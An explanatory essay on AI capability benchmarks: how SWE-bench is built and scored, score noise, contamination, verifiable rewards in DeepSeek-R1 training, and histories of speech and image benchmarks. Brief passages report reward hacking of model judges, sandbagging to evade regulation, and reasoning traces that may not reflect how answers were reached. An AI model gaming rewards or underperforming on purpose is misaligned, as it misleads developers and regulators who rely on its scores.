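# Capability benchmarks in AI: how they drive progress and how they serve marketing

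## What a capability benchmark is and who uses its score

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers and researchers use to measure what a model can do. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems, photographs to label or software bugs to fix. A program usually marks the answers, so a developer can test a new model cheaply and compare its score with those of older models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod at a known height.

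Many researchers credit benchmarks with much of AI's rapid improvement. Critics say companies now use them largely for marketing. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the rulers of AI in both senses of the word, because they measure AI and also govern how the field behaves.

### From a bug report to a published score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from real software faults recorded on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. When a user reports a fault and a programmer submits a repair, the site keeps both, often with new tests that check the repair. The team collected about 90,000 submitted changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 in which the repair made at least one failing test pass. A year later, 93 software developers screened a large sample of these tasks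 for OpenAI, which released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The procedure is typical of coding benchmarks, although auditors have since found flaws in the Verified subset too.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example task from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that a function named kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives this report and the codebase as it stood before the repair, but it never sees the tests. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it; here, the new test checks that kernS returns the right result for the same expression. The second group passed both before and after the repair, and these tests detect patches that fix one fault but cause another. The task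 counts as solved only if every test passes, and there is no partial credit.

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, retries, and limits on time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). A language model alone only produces text, so it needs a harness to search, open and edit the files in a SWE-bench codebase, which has about 3,000 on average. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one harness that shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors. The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI noted that on an easier 300-task version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% for the same model with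 a different harness.

The published score is an average, so a model that solves 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. The score goes onto a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark score. SWE-bench's website has one leaderboard for systems of every kind and another on which all models run in the same bare harness, with only a command line. Even on the second leaderboard, results from the first and second versions of the harness are not necessarily comparable, because the two versions read the model's commands differently. The research organisation Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks and overhauled its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Two scores reported for the same benchmark may therefore come from somewhat different tests.

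### What separates a score from an ability

The 500 tasks form a test set, the questions used for scoring, which developers should keep out of training. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) explains that the common version of MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, has the usual split between training and test data, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

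A benchmark also ranks models, and the ranking can carry over to another benchmark even when the scores do not. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that image-recognition models keep much the same order on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although their accuracies differ. A researcher choosing between two methods needs only the correct order, but a hospital that wants to know how often a model errs needs a score that remains accurate in its own setting.

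A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. MNIST became saturated long ago, and a wide range of networks now misread fewer than one digit in 200.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the competition site Codeforces had posted before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. Contamination can be accidental, since training data gathered from the internet can easily include a public test. If one model's training data contains more of the test than another's, contamination can distort their ranking as well as their scores.

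Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies multi-step mathematical reasoning as the intended ability for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that a program marks by exact match. GSM8K is valid to the extent that correct answers to its problems are good evidence of that ability. The same question applies to SWE-bench Verified. The developers who screened it estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten of its tasks within an hour, and Brand and Denain conclude that it mainly tests small, clearly described repairs in familiar Python projects. A score of 80% is therefore mainly a measure of success at such repairs, not of how much of software engineering a model has mastered.

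Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. For example, a team might tune its harness to SWE-bench Verified and raise its score without performing better on other code.

### How much of a lead is chance

Even a clean and valid benchmark gives only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the benchmark's makers might have used. Another draw would give a somewhat different score. For tasks marked right or wrong, the typical size of that difference, the standard error, depends on the share solved (p) and the number of tasks (n):

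standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 0.018

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose a rival scores 82%, a lead of ten tasks. A reader who has only the two published scores must combine their errors, which gives an error of about 2.5 points for the difference, so the lead would have to be nearly five points to pass the conventional test. A reader with the results for each task can estimate the difference more precisely, because tasks that both models solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. Wang (2025) made such comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. His rule of thumb, which also holds on SWE-bench Verified, is that the error of the difference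 is about as large as the error of a single score. By that rule, the lead would have to be roughly 3.5 points, so a two-point lead still would not pass.

At that level of noise, the two models would disagree on about 80 of the 500 tasks, and the leader would succeed on 45 of those and its rival on the other 35. A fair coin thrown 80 times splits at least that unevenly about three times in ten. The leader may be better, but one run on 500 tasks is weak evidence of that. It would take around 1,500 tasks for a two-point lead to stand out from chance.

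If anything, these intervals are too narrow. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from a single project, Django. A model that is good at Django work may gain on many of those tasks at once. Miller found that accounting for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. Language models' answers also vary somewhat at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

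Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same saved model. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 when he averaged results over five successive saved versions. A laboratory that compares its own variants can therefore detect improvements that an outsider could not see on a leaderboard. However, only 16% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

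### Four meanings of "drive"

The phrase "benchmarks drive progress" covers at least four mechanisms, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The simplest use of a benchmark is to show researchers which ideas work. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or had decided against it. A research engineer told them that without benchmarks there would be no feedback loop. A scientist on a product team said that when scores fell, colleagues went back to look for the mistake, sometimes late at night before a release. For this use, a benchmark must correctly rank the new version against the old one.

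Developers can also use a benchmark's format to train models. The kind of test that marks SWE-bench answers can also mark answers to practice tasks, which gives developers a verifiable reward, meaning a training signal computed by a program that checks whether an answer is right. The practice tasks have to differ from the benchmark's own, or the test set is contaminated. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects along with SWE-bench, but they used an older method, training a model on these tasks to imitate the human repairs. Errors in the checking program do more harm in training than in a test, because the model learns to produce whatever the program accepts.

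Benchmarks also help researchers coordinate. In the common task method, research groups use shared data, a fixed metric and a neutral scorer, so their results can be compared. Peer review reinforces this practice. One researcher interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that a paper whose method does not beat the benchmark will not get published. Researchers can coordinate around a benchmark even if it lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is supposed to, so a field can improve at the wrong thing.

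Finally, benchmarks draw money and talent. Barocas and colleagues quote the computational linguist Kenneth Church on an American speech-recognition programme of the 1980s, where charts of the regular scores helped sell the research to sponsors. An interviewee in the Hardy study said that a public dataset attracts technical staff to a problem. This effect depends on people believing the score, so it is hard to separate from marketing.

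### Who reads the score

A model's own developers read its benchmark scores most closely. In interviews by Hardy and colleagues, a bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get one released, though accounts differed. One engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project, while another had never seen a launch depend on a benchmark. All 19 interviewees worked in the United States, and each profession was represented by only a few of them. Developers also use benchmarks to measure risk. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench partly to track how well its models could act without supervision.

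Other researchers read scores to learn whether a method is worth copying, and they need enough detail about the harness to repeat the test.

Customers usually see a benchmark score in the blog post or press release that announces a new model. They want to know whether the model will do their particular job, and a general score is a poor guide to that. One of Hardy's interviewees asked whether a buyer should rely on models that all score 70 to 80% on a legal benchmark or wait for 95%. Most product staff in the study ran further tests of their own.

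Heads of technology companies also cite their results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders, according to Hardt's essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. But the one venture capitalist among Hardy's interviewees said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda".

Governments are the newest users of benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A developer who wants to avoid regulation may therefore prefer a low score. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging".

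### Two claims to test

To claim that benchmarks cause progress is to claim that AI would have improved more slowly without them. Hardt holds a strong version of this claim, that competition on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances, but he concedes that this is hindsight rather than an established scientific result. Rising scores cannot settle the question, because they would also have risen if larger computers and more data had caused all the improvement and benchmarks had only measured it.

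The claim that benchmarks serve sales means that companies publish scores to win customers and investors, and perhaps succeed. Testing this claim requires different evidence, such as which results companies choose to show and whether buyers or markets respond.

Benchmarks can both drive progress and serve marketing. An engineer can use a set of tasks to find a fault in a model, and the marketing department can put the resulting score in a chart. Sales may even fund the engineering, since a score that impresses buyers justifies the expense of raising it. The two roles conflict only if commercial pressure distorts scores so badly that the rankings are also wrong, because then the engineer is relying on misleading results too.

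## The argument that fast, automatic scoring speeds up research

The argument that benchmarks cause progress rests on four premises. First, research advances mostly by trial and error, so a field that tries more ideas finds more good ones. Second, slow, expensive feedback limits how many ideas researchers can try. Third, a benchmark makes feedback fast and inexpensive, and makes different groups' results comparable. Fourth, a higher score usually means that a model is better at something people want. If any of these premises is false, benchmarks may still be useful, but they would not explain why AI improves so quickly.

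### Shared data, shared code and contests

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho credits AI's rapid progress to three research habits more than to any single invention such as deep learning. Researchers share their data, share code that others can run at once, and compete on challenge problems with a public leaderboard, a form of the common task method. Donoho calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher who hears of a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score rises.

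He also describes what goes wrong when one habit is missing. Researchers who share data and code but have no agreed task have no shared score to improve. In the million-dollar Netflix Challenge for better film recommendations, competitors did not generally share code, so others could not build on their methods. In much clinical research, patient records are private, so outsiders cannot try their methods on the same data. When all three habits are present, researchers copy and adjust the method behind each new top score.

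Donoho's best evidence is that contests raised performance in recognizing faces, fingerprints and speech for decades before deep learning, using quite different techniques, and continued as the techniques changed. His comparison between fields is weaker, because it rests on examples rather than measured rates of progress. Fields tend to adopt contests when their problems are easy to score, and those fields might have progressed quickly without them.

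A method can also spread for the wrong reasons when it is easy to adopt. Donoho watched biologists who study gene activity in single cells adopt a software package called Seurat almost overnight. He examined several competitors and concluded that biologists had chosen Seurat largely because it was the easiest to adopt and drew attractive plots.

### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Other tasks go the opposite way: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result, and he lists five conditions:

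- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

Most benchmarks fail the last condition because they mark each answer right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions produces a graded score.

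He thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A programmer with a set of tests can learn almost at once whether a piece of code works.

As support, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few popular hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the record cannot show that AI solved the others because they were easy to check. His prediction that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify is also hard to refute, since anyone can call an unsolved task unsolvable.

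### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on speed. A software team tests 10 ideas a day on a benchmark, while a laboratory team tests 4 a year in physical experiments. Each idea has a 2% chance of producing a usable gain.

software team: 10 × 365 × 0.02 = 73 gains a year

laboratory team: 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 gains a year

The laboratory would wait more than 12 years, on average, for one gain. Now suppose that all the laboratory's gains are real, but only 30% of the software team's gains also help outside the benchmark. The software team still has about 22 useful gains a year. The laboratory would have only four a year even if every experiment succeeded, though they could be larger.

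If both teams' trials are equally likely to succeed, the fast team falls behind only when the share of its successes that transfer is smaller than the slow team's number of trials divided by its own. Here that ratio is 4/3,650, or about 0.1%, so a very poor benchmark can still beat an experiment that takes three months.

Developers rarely face such a lopsided choice, and the alternative to a benchmark is more often a somewhat slower, more realistic test, such as a trial with users. If 30% of benchmark gains transfer to real use, the benchmark has to allow more than 3.3 times as many trials to produce more real gains than the realistic test. If the laboratory bought robots and ran 1,500 trials a year, it would find 30 real gains, more than the software team's 22.

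The example also favors the fast team by assuming that the 51 gains that fail to transfer do no harm. If each of them made the model worse in ordinary use by a little under half the value of a real gain, they would cancel the 22 good ones. The example ignores chance, too. Of the 3,650 ideas, 3,577 have no real effect, but about 2.5% of useless changes pass the usual 95% test as improvements. That produces about 89 false gains, more than the 73 true ones. The team could remove nearly all the false gains by testing the apparent winners again on fresh questions, which is practical when trials take few resources.

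The third assumption is that the chance of success stays at 2% however many ideas the team has tried, but Donoho expects otherwise. Programs can already vary a method's settings automatically and keep whatever scores best, and he predicts that they will quickly use up the value of each idea a person supplies. More trials would then bring only small improvements until someone had another idea.

### From a checker to a reward

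In these examples a person reads the score and decides what to try next. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can remove the need for that person. Each trial is then a single answer, and a developer can run millions. In older versions the reward depended on people's judgements of the answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that verifiable rewards do not need this human feedback.

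A checker becomes a verifiable reward in five steps:

1. Developers collect practice questions whose answers a program can mark.
2. The model writes a group of answers to one question, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The checker gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an "advantage", A = (r − mean)/standard deviation.
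5. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change to keep training stable, then moves on to new questions.

This is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for the purpose. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program reinforces everything in the four right answers, without any information about why they were right.

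If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in only about 15% of groups of 16. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this shortage of rewards as particularly severe when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning. The model also learns nothing from questions it always gets right, so practice questions become less useful as it improves, much as benchmarks do when they saturate.

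### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration of the method. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large language model trained only to predict text. Developers normally teach such a model to imitate worked examples before using reinforcement learning. The team skipped that stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

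R1-Zero received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked mathematics answers against the known ones and ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The team decided against using a second neural network to judge the reasoning tasks because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

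At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. That comes to more than five million answers over 10,400 steps, far more than a team of people could plausibly have graded. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each question. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors. During training, the answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

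When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long to run. The finished model was not much better at these tasks than DeepSeek's earlier model. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument, because a single team used the same method with fast and slow feedback and reported that slow feedback limited its progress. However, software tasks may also be harder to learn for other reasons.

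The team's longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says the team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. For writing and general helpfulness, the team did need a neural network as judge, but used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* draws the same contrast between mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answers, and people's preferences in reading, which are subjective.

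Verifiable rewards have since become standard for training models in mathematical reasoning, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), but researchers still disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities. Models already show some backtracking and self-checking before it. Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled answers from a base model, without training it further, and reported results close to GRPO's on a set of 500 mathematics problems. In some experiments, even random rewards raised scores. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that V3 Base's extensive training on mathematics and code equipped it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

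Whichever side is correct, a model that is right 78% of the time is more useful than one that is right 16% of the time. But the dispute matters for forecasts. If the rewards mainly make existing ability more reliable, progress by this route depends on what the base model has already learned, and additional trials will produce smaller and smaller gains.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding a model for its final answer is not enough to ensure that its written reasoning led to that answer, or that another model could predict the answer from the reasoning alone. People who want to use the written reasoning to monitor a model therefore cannot assume that the reasoning improves along with the score.

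### Who paid for the answer key

Scoring is easy only after someone has worked out the answers. Wei calls preparing them in advance "front-loading" and treats it as a way to make more tasks checkable, but it also makes much of the work easy to overlook. The answers for protein structure prediction, for example, came from years of laboratory measurements. SWE-bench could use software bugs as tasks only because programmers had already fixed them and written tests.

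DeepSeek had to create test cases for some of its programming problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team gathered 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites that keep their test cases private, so it used an older DeepSeek model to write programs that generated new ones. The team discarded test cases that correct submissions failed, and kept sets that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. The automatic checker therefore relied on past submissions whose results were already known.

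If each of the invented laboratory's four yearly experiments supplied one entry in an answer key, the laboratory would need 125 years to produce a key with 500 entries. Fifty such laboratories would need two and a half years. Thousands of researchers could then use the key with almost no time or expense, which is a real advantage. But a fair comparison of digital and physical research has to count the years spent on the key, and Wei's contrast leaves them out.

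An answer key also contains only what people already know. Researchers can use it to check whether a method predicts the results of past experiments, but if the method proposes a new drug or diet, someone still has to run the trial.

### More trials or more computing power

The rival explanation for AI's progress is that companies trained bigger models on more data, and benchmarks only measured the result. Donoho calls this "brutal scaling" and agrees that it worked. By his account, leading companies' models grew by factors of hundreds of thousands or even millions in a decade. He considers the scaling a speculative bet that paid off through luck.

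Donoho objects that scaling brings little improvement for the resources it uses. Performance improves with size according to a power law whose exponent is close to zero, so each further improvement needs a multiple of the previous resources. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, cutting a model's errors by 10% takes about eight times the resources. Donoho concluded in 2023 that training costs could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold, and that brute-force scaling was unlikely to work as well in the next decade as it had in the last. This forecast does not establish how much of the past improvement came from scaling.

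Donoho's own figures make it hard to separate the effect of benchmarks on past progress from the effect of greater computing power. He estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, and that better ways of organising computation added another factor of 1,000. Data sharing, code sharing and online contests spread in the same years. A clean test would need two research communities with the same computers, only one of which had benchmarks.

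Donoho's one argument about both technique and computing power concerns image recognition, which deep learning took over after a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. He notes that researchers later found a different design that could have achieved the same jump in performance with far less computation. If so, the jump required neither deep learning nor so much computing power. But those researchers had the benefit of hindsight, and the example covers only one result.

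Donoho acknowledges that the leading companies have built the best-known language models even though most of them often share neither data nor models. He expects their lead to be temporary, because outsiders who share their work will catch up. A reader commenting on the blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* calls this optimism naive, since companies have good reason to keep code secret when secrecy is worth more to them than sharing. If closed laboratories can advance quickly, public sharing is less essential than Donoho thinks. Fast feedback may still be essential, because a company can run benchmarks privately. The objection is therefore weaker against Wei's version of the argument, which does not depend on openness.

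The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggests that automatic checking and computing power depend on each other, so credit for the results can't be divided cleanly between them. Guo and colleagues write that this kind of training needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. More computing power produces more answers, but the model learns from them only if they can be checked. The one jump in performance they report came when they doubled the maximum length of the model's answers, which let it spend more computation on each problem.

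### Valuable tasks that are hard to check

Scores clearly track what people want when the test problem is the very problem they want solved. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing many candidate solutions, checking them automatically and building on the best. One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of a fixed size. The solution doesn't need to transfer to other problems, and Wei notes that what machine learning researchers would normally call overfitting is harmless here.

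Most benchmarks, however, stand in for something else. The contest problems in R1-Zero's training had definite answers, but few people need those answers. Wei expects a "jagged" pattern, in which AI is much better at tasks that are easy to verify. If he is right, AI will improve fastest in areas where checking is easy, largely regardless of their value to society.

Donoho lists further distortions among his open research questions. Contestants prefer methods with convenient shared code, so they may neglect older techniques that work better on ordinary tables of data. They also get little credit for a much less costly method that performs about as well, because most leaderboards do not measure cost. In remarks reproduced in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, Jessica Hullman agrees that easy reproduction has driven machine learning's success. She adds that it can be hard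 to tell how much of the apparent success comes from fitting methods to the standard benchmarks. She had just seen a graph showing that models' guaranteed resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had hardly improved in seven or eight years.

### Writing metrics to steer research

If researchers pursue whatever the field measures, anyone who writes a popular benchmark can influence what they work on. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, wants people to use this influence deliberately. Its guide *Devising ML Metrics*, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, encourages those who care about a neglected problem to turn it into a metric that other researchers will want to improve.

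Much of the guide's advice is about making feedback fast and clear. It says a benchmark should be able to detect an improvement of one percentage point, which usually takes at least a few thousand questions. Wang's rule of thumb for the error in the difference between two scores implies about 6,000 questions when scores are near 80%. Models should score low at first, so that researchers see room for progress. The software should be easy to run, and scoring should be automatic, because human judgements are expensive and suggest that the benchmark's makers have not worked out what good performance is. The guide also recommends a single overall number with a clear minimum and maximum, which newcomers can understand immediately and companies can easily use in advertisements.

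The guide acknowledges that researchers can exploit a benchmark's quirks instead of solving the underlying problem, and that reviewers do not always notice. It recommends varied questions from many sources, which are harder to game than thousands of questions from one formula. It also warns that models may solve a benchmark without solving the underlying problem, and that the field then needs a new benchmark that shows what models still cannot do.

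The strategy is a problem for people who think AI is already advancing too fast. If a good safety metric speeds up safety research, a good capability benchmark should speed up capabilities in the same way. Hendrycks himself helped create MMLU and MATH, two widely used capability benchmarks for language models. With verifiable rewards, developers can also train on practice tasks in the benchmark's format, which adds to the worry.

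The harm a new public benchmark does depends on what developers would have done without it. A large company can write its own tests, so a public one may not speed it up much, while letting outsiders see how capable its models are. A benchmark should speed developers up most when it measures an ability that no one has yet learned to score, because its author has done the hardest part of the work for all of them.

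## Case histories from speech, vision, proteins and computer hardware

People who credit benchmarks with progress usually cite speech recognition, image recognition, protein structure prediction and computer hardware, four fields that adopted a common test and then improved quickly. Data or computing power was also growing in all four at the time, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement.

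### Speech recognition

In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the Bell Laboratories research executive John Pierce, persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, so that nobody learned anything definite. The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of a pioneer of the field, that the letter did even more damage than the committee's report. Most American companies and universities either limited themselves to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one familiar speaker, or abandoned speech recognition.

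The US defence research agency DARPA tried again soon afterwards. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, reports that a study group set a target in 1971 for a system that by 1976 could handle about 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests. The competing groups had this target but worked on different tasks, so their results were hard to compare. American funding then dried up until the mid-1980s.

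Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had meanwhile been working on general dictation since 1972. It used recorded examples to estimate how probable each sequence of words was, instead of writing rules of grammar and pronunciation. The group compared algorithms on the same training and test material with a fixed, automatic score. Liberman sees this as an answer to Pierce's objection, since each comparison was a proper experiment. He credits Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, with extending the comparison to competing research groups, an approach called the common task method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces many of the method's principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on handwritten characters. Highleyman shared his data with other researchers by post.

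DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a San Diego workshop, gives the rules for an early round of tests. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards selected 100 recorded sentences from ten speakers for systems meant to understand anyone, and another 100 from four speakers for systems trained on a particular voice. The sentences averaged about eight words and came from a set of 2,200 that the contractor BBN had written around a single task with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words. The contractors had to run each test with and without a grammar that narrowed the choice of the next word. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none.

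DARPA had planned to use 1,200 sentences in each set, but the participants agreed that systems were too slow, and probably too inaccurate, to justify so many. With 100 sentences and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, so a lead of several points could easily have been due to chance.

Contamination was already a problem. Pallett barred contractors from tuning their systems to the test sentences but let them reuse the sentences to demonstrate different grammars and algorithms. He acknowledged that such extensive reuse amounted to training on the test. BBN and Carnegie Mellon University, the two contractors that received the test material, also had all 2,200 sentences, and some of the grammars fitted that whole set, including the test sentences.

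The systems were also very slow. Visitors to both sites read 30 sentences aloud. The computer was supposed to recognise each one before the speaker continued, but it got through only three to five in half an hour. Carnegie Mellon's word-finding component relied on more than 150 pronunciation rules. By 1990 Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues at the same university had built Sphinx, which used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds. They reported 96% word accuracy on the same 1,000-word task with a grammar and 82% without one.

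The metric improved as well. The 1987 rules required contractors to report the percentage of words recognised but made the count of added words optional. Suppose a speaker says ten words, and a system gets nine right and one wrong and adds three that nobody said. It has recognised 90% of the words. Ruder, in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, explains that researchers later settled on the word error rate, which also counts additions:

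word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions)/words spoken = (1 + 0 + 3)/10 = 40%

Progress after that was gradual. Ruder notes that systems took more than 15 years to surpass human performance on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations. Liberman describes the progress as many small algorithmic improvements, with no major breakthrough. Researchers at first complained that the frequent tests were like going back to kindergarten. Barocas and colleagues quote Kenneth Church, who wrote that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

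### Did the first results revive funding or end it?

Quanta Magazine and Liberman give nearly opposite accounts of how DARPA's speech benchmarks affected funding. According to Quanta, the first benchmark, in 1987, showed that the best AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods, and this result helped bring on an AI winter in which funding dried up for 25 years. Liberman writes that measurable progress kept the money coming, and that DARPA extended the method to translation, summarisation, text retrieval and other problems.

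Documents from the time support Liberman's main point. In the foreword to DARPA's 1987 proceedings, the organiser lists nine participating institutions, calls the March tests a dress rehearsal, and mentions a demonstration planned for October and a second phase of the programme, which suggests that DARPA was not about to withdraw its support. But the documents raise doubts about Liberman's dates. *Speech Recognition* (ed. Baumann, 1986), the proceedings of an earlier DARPA workshop, covers work from September 1985 onwards, so some money had returned before 1986. The 1987 foreword also names a Commander Sears, not Wayne, as programme manager.

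Quanta's version fits expert systems better than speech recognition. *A brief history of AI* (2021) attributes the AI winter of the late 1980s to companies that had promised too much from these systems, which were built on rules taken from human specialists. It dates the end of that winter to the mid-1990s and credits hidden Markov models with helping researchers back into industry. A benchmark on which statistical methods won could well have hurt rule-based AI while helping speech recognition. Liberman also somewhat overstates how stable funding was. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reports that DARPA's speech funding declined in the late 1990s, a decade after the supposed collapse.

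It is harder to say how much the method contributed to the technical gains. Jelinek's group had used statistical methods for 14 years before Wayne's programme, so DARPA's tests did not produce these methods, but they probably helped them spread. Bob Moore, quoted in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that the approach could not be useful. About five years later he began meeting Jelinek often, many times at DARPA's gatherings, and gradually changed his mind. AAAI, whose magazine summarised a later history of the field by Liberman and Wayne, two of the method's strongest advocates, credits long-term funding, larger collections of language data and rapidly growing computing power as well as the common task method.

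The practice took a while to reach the rest of language research. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s. They recalled an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables. One described the older grants as money for crazy ideas that might lead to a breakthrough.

### ImageNet and the 2012 result

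ImageNet began as an attempt to collect labelled photographs for the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. Its creators gathered candidate pictures from search engines and the photo site Flickr, then paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each picture showed. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, according to Barocas and colleagues. The first release had some three million pictures in around 5,000 categories.

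The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and used only 1,000 of the categories, including 118 breeds of dog. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran them on test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if all five were wrong. The winners' error rates were about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, cut the rate to 15.3%, while the next-best team had 26.2%. The 11-point lead was too large to be due to chance, since the test used 100,000 photographs.

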